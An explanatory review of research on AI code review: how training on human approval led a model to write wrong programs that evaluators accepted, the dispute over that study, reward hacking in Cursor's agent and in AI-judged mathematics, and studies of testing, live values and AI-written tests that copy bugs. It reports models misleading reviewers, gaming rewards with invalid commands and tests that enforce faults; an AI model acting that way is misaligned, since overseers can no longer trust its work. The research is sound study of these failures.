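where c is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that people accept, and f is the false acceptance rate. Suppose half of a model's programs are right, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 55%. If training raises the share of right programs to 70%, approval reaches 65%. It also reaches 65% if the share of right programs stays at half and the false acceptance rate rises to 50%. A developer who measures only approval can't tell these two outcomes apart.

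### Rewarding two simple tests

Wen and colleagues looked for the second outcome in an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems with about 34 tests each. They then applied reinforcement learning and compared the programs the model wrote before and after that stage.

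The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

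This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with their judgements at only 0.49, so the judgements depended less closely on whether a program worked than on whether it passed the two easiest tests.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience then judged programs for a sample of 250 problems, without knowing whether a program came from before or after training. The researchers had hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were very careless in a trial round. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They rated their confidence that the program was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict at 75% earned $2, the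 same as answering "unsure", so evaluators in doubt lost nothing by guessing at 75%.

After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems where both versions of the model had failed, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the rise. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the increase was only just significant (p = 0.049). Most of the additional wrong approvals were made at 75% confidence, so the evaluators still had some doubts about those programs.

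Less effort doesn't explain the result either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. But they used about nine of their ten minutes in both conditions, and a longer limit might have let them catch more errors.

### How the wrong programs got through

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Any small set of tests misses some errors, but this training had also favoured programs that pass small, simple tests.

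In one problem from the paper, a program must decide whether two parallel lines can cover a given set of points. The trained model's program prints "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, the smallest number the problem allows. That answer is right unless all three lie on one line, so an evaluator who tried a few small inputs could easily see only correct results. The program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the full test set.

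The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branching paths. Evaluators often began by looking for fragile lines, such as one that might read past the end of a list. They found such lines in the starting model's programs, but the trained model wrote fewer of them. When evaluators could not follow a program's logic, they relied on their tests.

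Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about an array, or list, containing only the numbers 1 and −1. Each query gives a range of positions. The program must print 1 if rearranging the whole array could make the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. A correct program only has to check that the range has an even length and that the array contains enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half.

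The starting model's program sorts the array and checks whether the numbers at the two ends of the range cancel out. This check is in a separate short function, where a reader can see that it leaves out the numbers in between. The trained model's program sorts the queries, keeps a running total, and uses nested loops and conditions. It doesn't account for rearrangement, and it subtracts only one number from the total when it should subtract all the numbers before the range. It also prints 0 for every range that ends at the last position.

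Following both programs by hand on three small inputs gives these results:

| Array | Range | Correct answer | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trained model's program gets the first two right by accident. It passed every test its evaluator wrote, but it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

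The last row is puzzling because an array of 1 and −1 is one of the simplest inputs to try. Perhaps the evaluator never tried a range that ended at the last position and should have given 1. The evaluator may also have expected the wrong result, or the printed program may differ slightly from the one the evaluator ran.

In two other published examples, the trained model's program was still wrong but passed more of the full tests than the starting model's (26.8% against 0%, and 44.7% against 34.2%).

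The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the new probe did little better than guessing on the model trained on reviewers' approval.

### Code misled these reviewers

Evaluators in the programming experiment saw a problem and a program, but no written argument that the program was correct. The result is therefore evidence about code that passes a quick check, but not direct evidence about persuasive explanations.

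In the other half of the paper, written arguments misled people. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge the answer. Training raised the false acceptance rate from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chat preferences. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing.

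### A dispute about the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code could have caused much of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but dispute that the original experiment shows this happening under standard RLHF.

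Their strongest evidence concerns question answering. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the text the question was about, so it could not reward correctness. The model in training received only the opening of the text, which GPT-4o rated as too short to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could do little except guess and argue well for its guess.

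Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model and, using the original setup, reproduced the rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the texts again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text. The researchers did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

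The programming setup had milder faults. The training code truncated about 35% of the problem statements (a later passage in the critique says roughly 30%) and limited programs to 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense code, and that the missing text may have encouraged complicated code to cover cases the remaining text didn't describe. Both could make programs harder to review. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

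Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, meant to imitate people who lack the time to read a long article or write many tests. They considered the misleading of people unintended because they had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and because the flaws in the rewards differed enough from those of real evaluators. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may still do this.

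This reply is more convincing for programming than for question answering. Real reviewers do write only a few tests, and the paper describes that choice. The paper doesn't mention the shortened texts, though, and few developers would knowingly ask a model about passages it hasn't received.

### What survives

The best evidence for the programming result is a control run in the original paper. Wen and colleagues trained the model again, rewarding a program only if it passed all of its tests, and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. Evaluators' confidence also matched their accuracy better. This run probably used the same length limits. If so, those limits alone can't explain why people accepted so many more wrong programs after the two-test training.

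The higher false acceptance rate could explain most of the 14.3-point rise in approval. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, similar to the original figure. If accuracy stayed near that level, about 65% of programs were wrong, and an 18.3-point increase in the false acceptance rate would add about 12 points to approval (0.65 × 18.3).

The programming experiment probably shows that rewarding what evaluators check produces wrong code that they accept. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it comes from ten evaluators and one small model, with unresolved faults in the training. The experiment is also weak evidence about how often RLHF has this effect in commercial models. Its reward was modeled on the evaluators' testing habits, with no human ratings used in training, so some rise in their approval was to be expected. The question-answering result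 is weaker still, because its main finding disappeared in the only version anyone has rerun with the full text.

### Approval as a reward in newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the human half of the programming experiment with a current model. Newer work covers parts of the process instead.

Some developers now train models for coding ability and for approval in separate stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, has one stage of reinforcement learning for coding and another for RLHF. The RLHF stage trains the model to give concise, helpful and harmless final answers, with a penalty for length. If other developers do the same, training on approval may now affect the explanation more than the code. *Rufus-Air* also warns that reward scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

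For code, reward models can be poor predictors even of what developers approve. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI judges with developers' real choices between two AI outputs. The two reward models tested, both small, agreed with developers between 46% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In chats about code, the AI judges tended to favor longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. Training a model against such a judge could therefore make its explanations longer than developers want. The developers' choices also don't measure whether the code was correct.

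According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies found that some forms of agreeing with the user grew stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters prefer answers that affirm their views. This tendency would be unhelpful to a reviewer who asks an assistant to confirm that its code is safe, though the studies mostly concern other subjects.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on what its users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

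0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Correctness does not appear in the formula. A wrong suggestion that 60% of users would accept has an expected reward of 0.35, while a right one that only 20% would accept has an expected reward of −0.05. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of incorrect suggestions, but it doesn't report whether the accepted ones were right more often.

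Cursor later applied the idea to its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether a user accepts it, because the user may later find a bug and remove the code. But users typically responded within an hour of an edit, and a security hole can go unnoticed for much longer.

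The training also had two unintended effects. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool and that each such failure serves as a bug report. That holds for failures people can see, such as an agent that stops editing, but users won't complain about wrong code that they believe is right.

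Some other bad rewards produce obvious failures. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes a model rewarded only for code quality that began to produce empty code or comments, which scored well. A reviewer would reject an empty program. The programs in the two-test experiment were more dangerous because they looked finished and ran correctly on the inputs people tried.

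The clearest recent evidence that approval can rise while correctness falls comes from mathematics, with an AI model as the reviewer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each written solution and decided whether the final answer was right. As training went on, the weaker model approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. Unlike the programming experiment, this one had the reviewer read a written argument, but it did not test human reviewers.

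Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without it. In early trials with no word limit, the critic's arguments grew longer and it won almost every case, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

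## What running the code shows that reading does not

Running the code lets a reviewer observe what it does on one input, and the output is the same whether the accompanying explanation is confident, hesitant or missing. The explanation is a claim by whoever wrote the code, and a long argument can sway a judge, as it did in the mathematics experiment.

The first "/safedir" function came with the explanation "It checks the prefix, so outside files cannot be opened." Suppose a reviewer runs it on a Linux computer with a file called "notes.txt" in "/safedir".

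| Input | What the explanation promises | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| "/safedir/notes.txt" | Nothing, since this file is inside | The open notes file |
| "/etc/passwd" | Refusal | `None`, a refusal |
| "/safedir/../etc/passwd" | Refusal | The open list of user accounts |

The third run refutes the claim that outside files cannot be opened by opening one. The reviewer can see this without knowing what two dots mean in a path, but she has to print the file's contents, because the name Python stores for the file still starts with "/safedir".

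The second run agrees with the explanation but gives her no reason to believe it, because the faulty function refuses "/etc/passwd" just as a correct one would. Any piece of evidence changes the odds by the same rule:

odds that the code is wrong = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the code is wrong ÷ chance of it if the code is right).

Suppose 20% of functions have the prefix fault and the rest are correct, and a model adds a reassuring sentence to 95% of the correct functions and 90% of the faulty ones. Reading that sentence lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 19%. Seeing the function refuse "/etc/passwd" leaves the chance at 20%, because faulty functions refuse that path too. Seeing it refuse "/safedir/../etc/passwd" lowers the chance to zero, because every function with this fault accepts that path. The percentages are invented, but they show that, depending on the input,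 a reviewer can learn far more from running the code than from reading an explanation, or learn nothing.

An agent's statement that all tests pass is still only a claim until the reviewer runs the tests or sees their output.

### Choosing a test to ask about

Someone still has to think of the third input. In TiCoder, a system by Fakhoury and colleagues in which users approve or reject proposed tests, a language model does this. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests for each request, and the computer runs every test on every candidate. Each time the user approves or rejects a test, TiCoder drops the candidates whose behavior conflicts with her answer.

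To decide which test to show, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass each test and those that fail it:

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group.

It picks the test with the highest score. The table shows the calculation for ten candidates. The last column assumes that exactly one candidate is right and that each is equally likely to be right.

| Pass | Fail | Score | Dropped if the user says yes | Dropped if she says no | Dropped on average |
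|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An even split removes half the candidates whatever the user answers. With a 9 to 1 split, the user will probably say yes, which removes only one candidate.

The formula ignores candidates that crash, which can waste a question. For one exercise, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving a score of 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. But the exercise's own solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", and TiCoder could not drop any candidates.

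The user's answer matters because the model's tests can be as wrong as its programs. In the paper's example, the model writes three candidate programs and three tests for the underscore function. One wrong candidate passes all three tests, while the right candidate passes only one, because the other two tests have wrong expected results. Picking the candidate that passes the most tests would select the wrong program. If the user rejects one of the faulty tests, that rules out both wrong candidates.

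### What 15 programmers did with it

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each did three short Python tasks, with up to 15 minutes for each and a different assistant each time. The suggestions for each task were four wrong programs from GPT-3.5 and a correct reference solution. Participants had to identify the correct program or say that there was none.

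The first assistant showed all five programs at once. The second began by asking participants whether each of two tests should pass or fail. The third gave them the inputs from those two tests and asked for the expected results. Correct answers to the second or third assistant's questions narrowed the choice to three or four programs. Participants could copy the programs from any of the assistants into their own editor and run them.

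| | No tests | Judging two tests | Supplying two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (out of 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced reported workload. The differences in time and confidence were not significant.

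These percentages don't fit three equal groups of 15, but the published averages fit groups of 15, 13 and 17 sessions, with 6, 11 and 11 correct answers. If those counts are right, Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.02 for the main comparison, though the test doesn't account for the same people using different assistants.

All participants could run the programs, so the study also doesn't compare running code with not running it. It tests whether people do better when a system proposes useful tests and removes some wrong programs for them. With fewer programs to choose from, the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in five to between one in four and one in three, too small a change to explain the whole improvement. The researchers had also chosen tests that would each catch one or two wrong programs, and a model's tests won't always be that useful.

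The mistakes show why proposed inputs might help. Three of the people who failed the underscore task had received no tests. One ran none of the programs, and the other two wrote tests that missed the bug.

Participants found it easier to recognise a correct result than to supply one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. This mistake makes TiCoder drop the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. However, participants rejected both wrong tests proposed for the underscore task, including one that expected "Hello_world" to be acceptable.

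### Gains with a user who never errs

In the paper's larger experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues had seven models write programs for two collections of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. They used each exercise's hidden solution, rather than a person, to answer TiCoder's questions. This simulates a user who always knows the right result, so they call the gains an upper bound.

With GPT-4-32k, one yes-or-no answer raised the share of exercises where the top-ranked program was correct from 67% to 82% on MBPP and from 61% to 76% on HumanEval. Four more answers added only two or three percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 points after five answers, but in the full results the average gain across the seven models is 33.5 points when the simulated user supplies correct results and about 26 points when it answers only yes or no.

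When the researchers put all of the exercises' own tests into GPT-4-32k's prompt, its programs were correct 81% of the time on MBPP and 70% on HumanEval. TiCoder, with one answered question, did slightly better on MBPP and clearly better on HumanEval. Even with the tests in its prompt, GPT-4-32k sometimes wrote programs that failed them. Running the programs catches such failures, although TiCoder also had the advantage of choosing from 100 programs.

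### Seeing the values inside a program

An output can look plausible when the reviewer doesn't know what it should be. Suppose a function must find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first if there is a tie. In "tagtag", the pairs "ta" and "ag" each occur twice, so the answer should be "ag". A function that ignores the tie rule might return "ta", which is one of the most common pairs. If the reviewer can also see the counts, the tie is obvious.

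For *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built an editor that shows such values next to each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Eight people used this editor, while nine used a version without the live values and had to press a button to run the code. Fifteen of the 17 participants were students.

Everyone did two tasks, with ten minutes and five AI suggestions for each. All five suggestions were wrong for the letter-pair task. Two were right for the other task, which was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs using Pandas, a Python library.

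All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without live values. Three people accepted a wrong program on the letter-pair task, and three ran out of time on the Pandas task before they had finished checking. The difference between the groups was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). Across both tasks, 5 of the 9 people without live values failed at least once, compared with 0 of the 8 people with them (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03). But this comparison is weak evidence because it combines two kinds of failure and was chosen after seeing the results.

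One of the three participants who accepted a wrong letter-pair program said that "reading the comments on what it was doing" had influenced their decision. According to its opening comment, the program resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. This participant had run the program on the supplied input, where two pairs were tied, but looked only at the final answer. Another ran the program and made the same mistake, and the third never ran it. In the group with live values, five of the eight found the fault by noticing the equal counts. Only one person without live values found it from values inside the program.

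People with live values spent less of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, which the researchers used as a measure of reading. On the Pandas task, they spent a median of 14% of their time there, compared with 30% for people without live values (p = 0.02). They also found that task less demanding and less frustrating. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that making a run easier to inspect leads to more accurate judgements. Their observations suggest a plausible way this could happen, but the study is too small to establish it. Showing live values also requires a program that already runs and an input small enough to follow, so the method would be harder to use on a change to a large system.

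### When reading the code works better

Long before AI assistants, researchers compared careful reading with testing. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, a report that became a journal article in 1987, had 42 students and 32 professionals look for faults in programs of 145 to 365 lines. The professionals worked for NASA and one of its contractors and had ten years' experience on average. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

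- Code reading: work out what each small part of the code does, combine these into a description of the whole program, and compare it with the specification.
- Functional testing: choose inputs from the specification, including values at the edges of the permitted range, then run the program and check the results.
- Structural testing: choose inputs until every statement in the program has run, then check the results against the specification.

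| Average number of faults found per program | First student group | Second student group | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 4.10 | 3.00 | 5.09 |
| Functional testing | 4.45 | 3.77 | 4.47 |
| Structural testing | 3.28 | 3.08 | 3.25 |

Professionals found the most faults by reading code, and they found them faster that way, at 3.3 per hour compared with 1.8 for each kind of testing. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. The second group showed no significant differences.

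The methods also found different faults. Reading was best at finding places where one part of a program was written with a wrong assumption about another, while functional testing was best at finding faults that sent the program down the wrong branch.

When people tested the code, the inputs they chose made 68% of the faults visible in the output. They noticed 70% of those, so they caught about 48% of all the faults (0.68 × 0.70). A person can therefore run the code, get output that clearly shows a fault, and still miss it, as happened with the tied letter pairs.

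Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average they estimated 75%, but they had found only about half. Code readers estimated most accurately, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and the actual shares. Functional testers' estimates did not correlate significantly with how many faults they had found. A reviewer who sees the code run successfully may therefore misjudge how much she has missed.

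### Reading the code or reading the reasons for it

The programs in that experiment contained no comments, so readers had to write their own account of what the code did before comparing it with the specification. Someone who reads an AI's explanation first can skip that step, so the good results for code reading are not evidence that reading explanations helps reviewers catch wrong code.

Basili and Selby considered the lack of comments a worst case for readers, because they expected helpful comments to improve performance and thought readers could ignore any that seemed suspect. But readers can ignore a false comment only if they suspect it, and the participant who trusted the comment about ties evidently didn't suspect it.

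Careful reading also takes time. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours looking for faults in each program. Skimming a long change for a few minutes is quite different, even if the reviewer also claims to have read the code. Reading does save a step, because a reader who finds a fault knows where it is, while a tester who sees a wrong result still has to find its cause.

Later experiments do not consistently favour reading. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, Roper, Wood and Miller had 47 students use similar methods on small C programs. The methods were about equally effective overall, and the best one depended on the program and its faults. A NASA report, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, ranks code reading first, but it appears to describe the same professionals as Basili and Selby's study, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

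In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran eight experiments with students at four universities and found both kinds of testing more effective than code reading. But only six of the experiments included reading, and the scoring favoured testing. Testers got credit for producing an input that would expose a fault, while readers had to report the fault itself. If testers miss 30% of visible faults, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, the scoring could account for a good part of testing's advantage. How well reading worked also varied a lot from program to program.

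The evidence supports both reading code and running it, since each catches faults that the other misses. Running AI-written code also gives reviewers evidence that a misleading explanation cannot alter. But these older experiments used small programs written by people, so they can't show how much this helps.

### An experiment that still seems to be missing

The most direct experiment would give the same wrong programs to four groups of reviewers. One group would also get an explanation, one test results, one both and one neither. Comparing how often each group accepted the programs would show how explanations and test results each affect acceptance, and whether test results still help when reviewers also have a persuasive explanation. No published experiment appears to have done this.

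Several studies come close to comparing explanations with tests. Kaufman and Murali varied the explanations of wrong assertions but not the test results that people saw. In Li and colleagues' experiment on comments, participants could run their own solutions against ten hidden tests, but the AI's code was always right. Gao and colleagues propose repeating their comparison of explanations using both right and wrong recommendations. That would measure whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, but not how they compare with tests.

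The four-group experiment would need to be larger than most studies in this field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 50% to 35% between two groups, researchers would need about 170 judgements of wrong code in each group, or 680 in all. They would need roughly twice as many to detect a 15-point difference in how much tests help with and without an explanation. Both figures assume independent judgements and would rise if each person judged several programs. Reviewers would also have to judge some correct programs, to show whether they were catching more errors or just rejecting more code.

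The researchers would also have to decide which tests to show. If reviewers saw only the passing tests for "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/etc/passwd", they might be more willing to accept the faulty function than if they had seen no tests.

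## How wrong code passes its tests

Code that goes wrong on only a few inputs will usually pass a short set of tests. Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a share p of all inputs, and each of k tests uses an input picked independently at random. The chance that the program passes every test is

(1 − p)^k.

| Share of inputs with a wrong result | Passes 3 tests | Passes 34 tests | Passes 300 tests |
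|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 3% | Almost never |
| 1% | 97% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Evaluators in the pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote two or three tests per program, while each problem came with about 34 tests of its own. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p random tests, where p is the fraction of inputs that trigger the fault. That is 30 tests if one input in ten triggers it and 300 if one in a hundred does.

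### Choosing harder inputs

The delivery function with `total > 50` wrongly charges £4 on an order of exactly £50. If orders come in whole pounds from £1 to £100, one input in 100 gives a wrong result, so 34 random tests would miss the fault 71% of the time. Three tests at £49, £50 and £51 would catch it. But chosen inputs can also be worse than random ones. Someone who tries the first "/safedir" function on a dozen ordinary file names has in effect run the same test twelve times, because none of the names contains two dots.

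Property-based testing is one way to try many more inputs. The tester writes a general rule, and the computer generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks every result against it, so nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. For code that writes an integer with commas, one rule is that removing the commas must give back the original number. If a fault breaks this rule for 1% of possible inputs, a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss it in about one of every 23,000 runs.

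The method works only if the rule is strong enough to expose the fault. "A larger order never costs more to deliver" is true of the delivery function even with its fault. The generator must also produce the difficult inputs. Random strings will almost never begin with "/safedir/../", so the tester would have to tell the generator to build paths from pieces such as ".." and the names of symbolic links. Choosing those pieces again requires some idea of what could go wrong.

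### Faults that the tests do not look for

Some faults don't change any result that the tests check. Participant 1008 in the experiment by Perry and colleagues asked the assistant for code to sign a message and received code that lacked a line to load a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code, which signed messages correctly but was insecure.

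Running the code revealed the missing line but not the security flaw. The usual flaw on this task, a weak source of random numbers, can let an attacker work out the secret key. The signatures are still valid, so a test that signs a message and checks the signature will pass. In the formula, p is zero for that kind of test, so adding more of them doesn't help. Tests that encrypt and then decrypt a message can't expose a trivial cipher either, because decryption always gives back the original.

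Participant 1045 asked for the C function that writes numbers with commas. The assistant first answered in JavaScript, then with C code that left out the commas, and finally with a function that gave the right output. The participant's tests missed three problems. The function could overflow on some integers, it ignored error codes from the library functions it called, and it reserved too little memory for its result. C marks the end of a string with an extra character, so "7,000,000" needs space for ten characters, not nine. A program that writes one character past the memory it reserved often still prints the right answer.

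Testing a different integer might have exposed the overflow, but finding the memory fault requires a different kind of check. Tools such as AddressSanitizer stop a C program when it writes outside the memory it has reserved, even if the output looks right. For the signing code, reading the library's documentation would probably have been more useful than another test. In both cases, someone first has to list what the code must do besides return the right output, and a programmer who doesn't know that random numbers matter for signatures won't list them.

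### Expected results copied from faulty code

When a model writes tests for existing code, it may take the expected results from what the code does. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked four older models whether assertions about Java code were right. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when it saw them with correct code, but 47% when the code contained a planted fault. Clear test and variable names gave the models some idea of what the programmer intended. When the researchers replaced these with names like "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on another set of tests fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

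*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied 318 Java methods that had contained real bugs. One method was supposed to compare two pieces of text, whatever type of object held them. The faulty version returned false when comparing "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. A model that saw this version wrote a test expecting false, so the test passed on the faulty code and would fail on the corrected code.

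The researchers had 11 models write tests from the faulty and the fixed version of each method. When the models worked from the faulty version, 3.84% of the tests asserted the buggy behavior as correct, compared with 0.46% when they worked from the fixed version. Only 2.98% of the tests written from the faulty version exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from the fixed version. Most of the other tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so tests missed the bug more often than they asserted it.

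Better models may not solve this. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most tests that expected the buggy behavior when given faulty code (r = 0.90). Models that analyze code well may also be better at working out what faulty code does and writing tests that treat that behavior as intended.

Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe what the method was meant to do, without quoting the code, and write tests from that description. They compared this with three alternatives. In every case the model could still see the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code.

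| What the model saw | Tests that asserted the bug | Tests that exposed the bug | Methods whose bug at least one test exposed, out of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

Models exposed bugs in more methods when they saw neither the code nor a description than when they saw the faulty code. Adding a description helped only a little while the code remained visible. Removing the code takes little effort, but the model still wrote the description from faulty code and may have carried the fault over. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, also points out this limitation. Even the best approach left more than three quarters of the bugs undetected.

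Showing the model the code is nevertheless common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 methods that use a language model to produce expected results, and 75% of them gave the model the program being tested.

### Tools that keep only passing tests

Many automatic test-writing tools make copying worse by accepting a test only if it passes on the current code. Because they treat the code as correct and a failing test as needing repair, they will revise or discard a test that exposes a fault in the code.

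*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examined AI-written tests for 145 changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. The researchers planted small faults that each project's own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code and revise them up to six times. Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests passed only on the faulty version, while between 2.4% and 4.8% exposed the fault. The researchers found the tests that exposed it only because they kept failing tests that ordinary tools would have thrown away.

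In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error when called with its defaults. The model wrote a test that passed only if the function raised that error. A reviewer who knew that functions should normally work with their defaults could have spotted the mistake by reading the test.

These percentages apply only to tests of code that is already faulty, not to AI-written tests in general. The model was also small and the faults were artificial. But the researchers followed the tests that enforced a fault through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still enforced it at the end. A developer who fixes the fault will see a test fail and may think the fix is wrong.

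### Writing tests before the code

A model that writes tests from the specification before it has seen any code can't copy the code's faults. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong programs that five models had written for Python exercises. They had the models write tests either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%.

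Tests that models wrote from both the description and the code caught 13.2 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, and only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap. With one self-checking method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from descriptions alone, but caught fewer faults.

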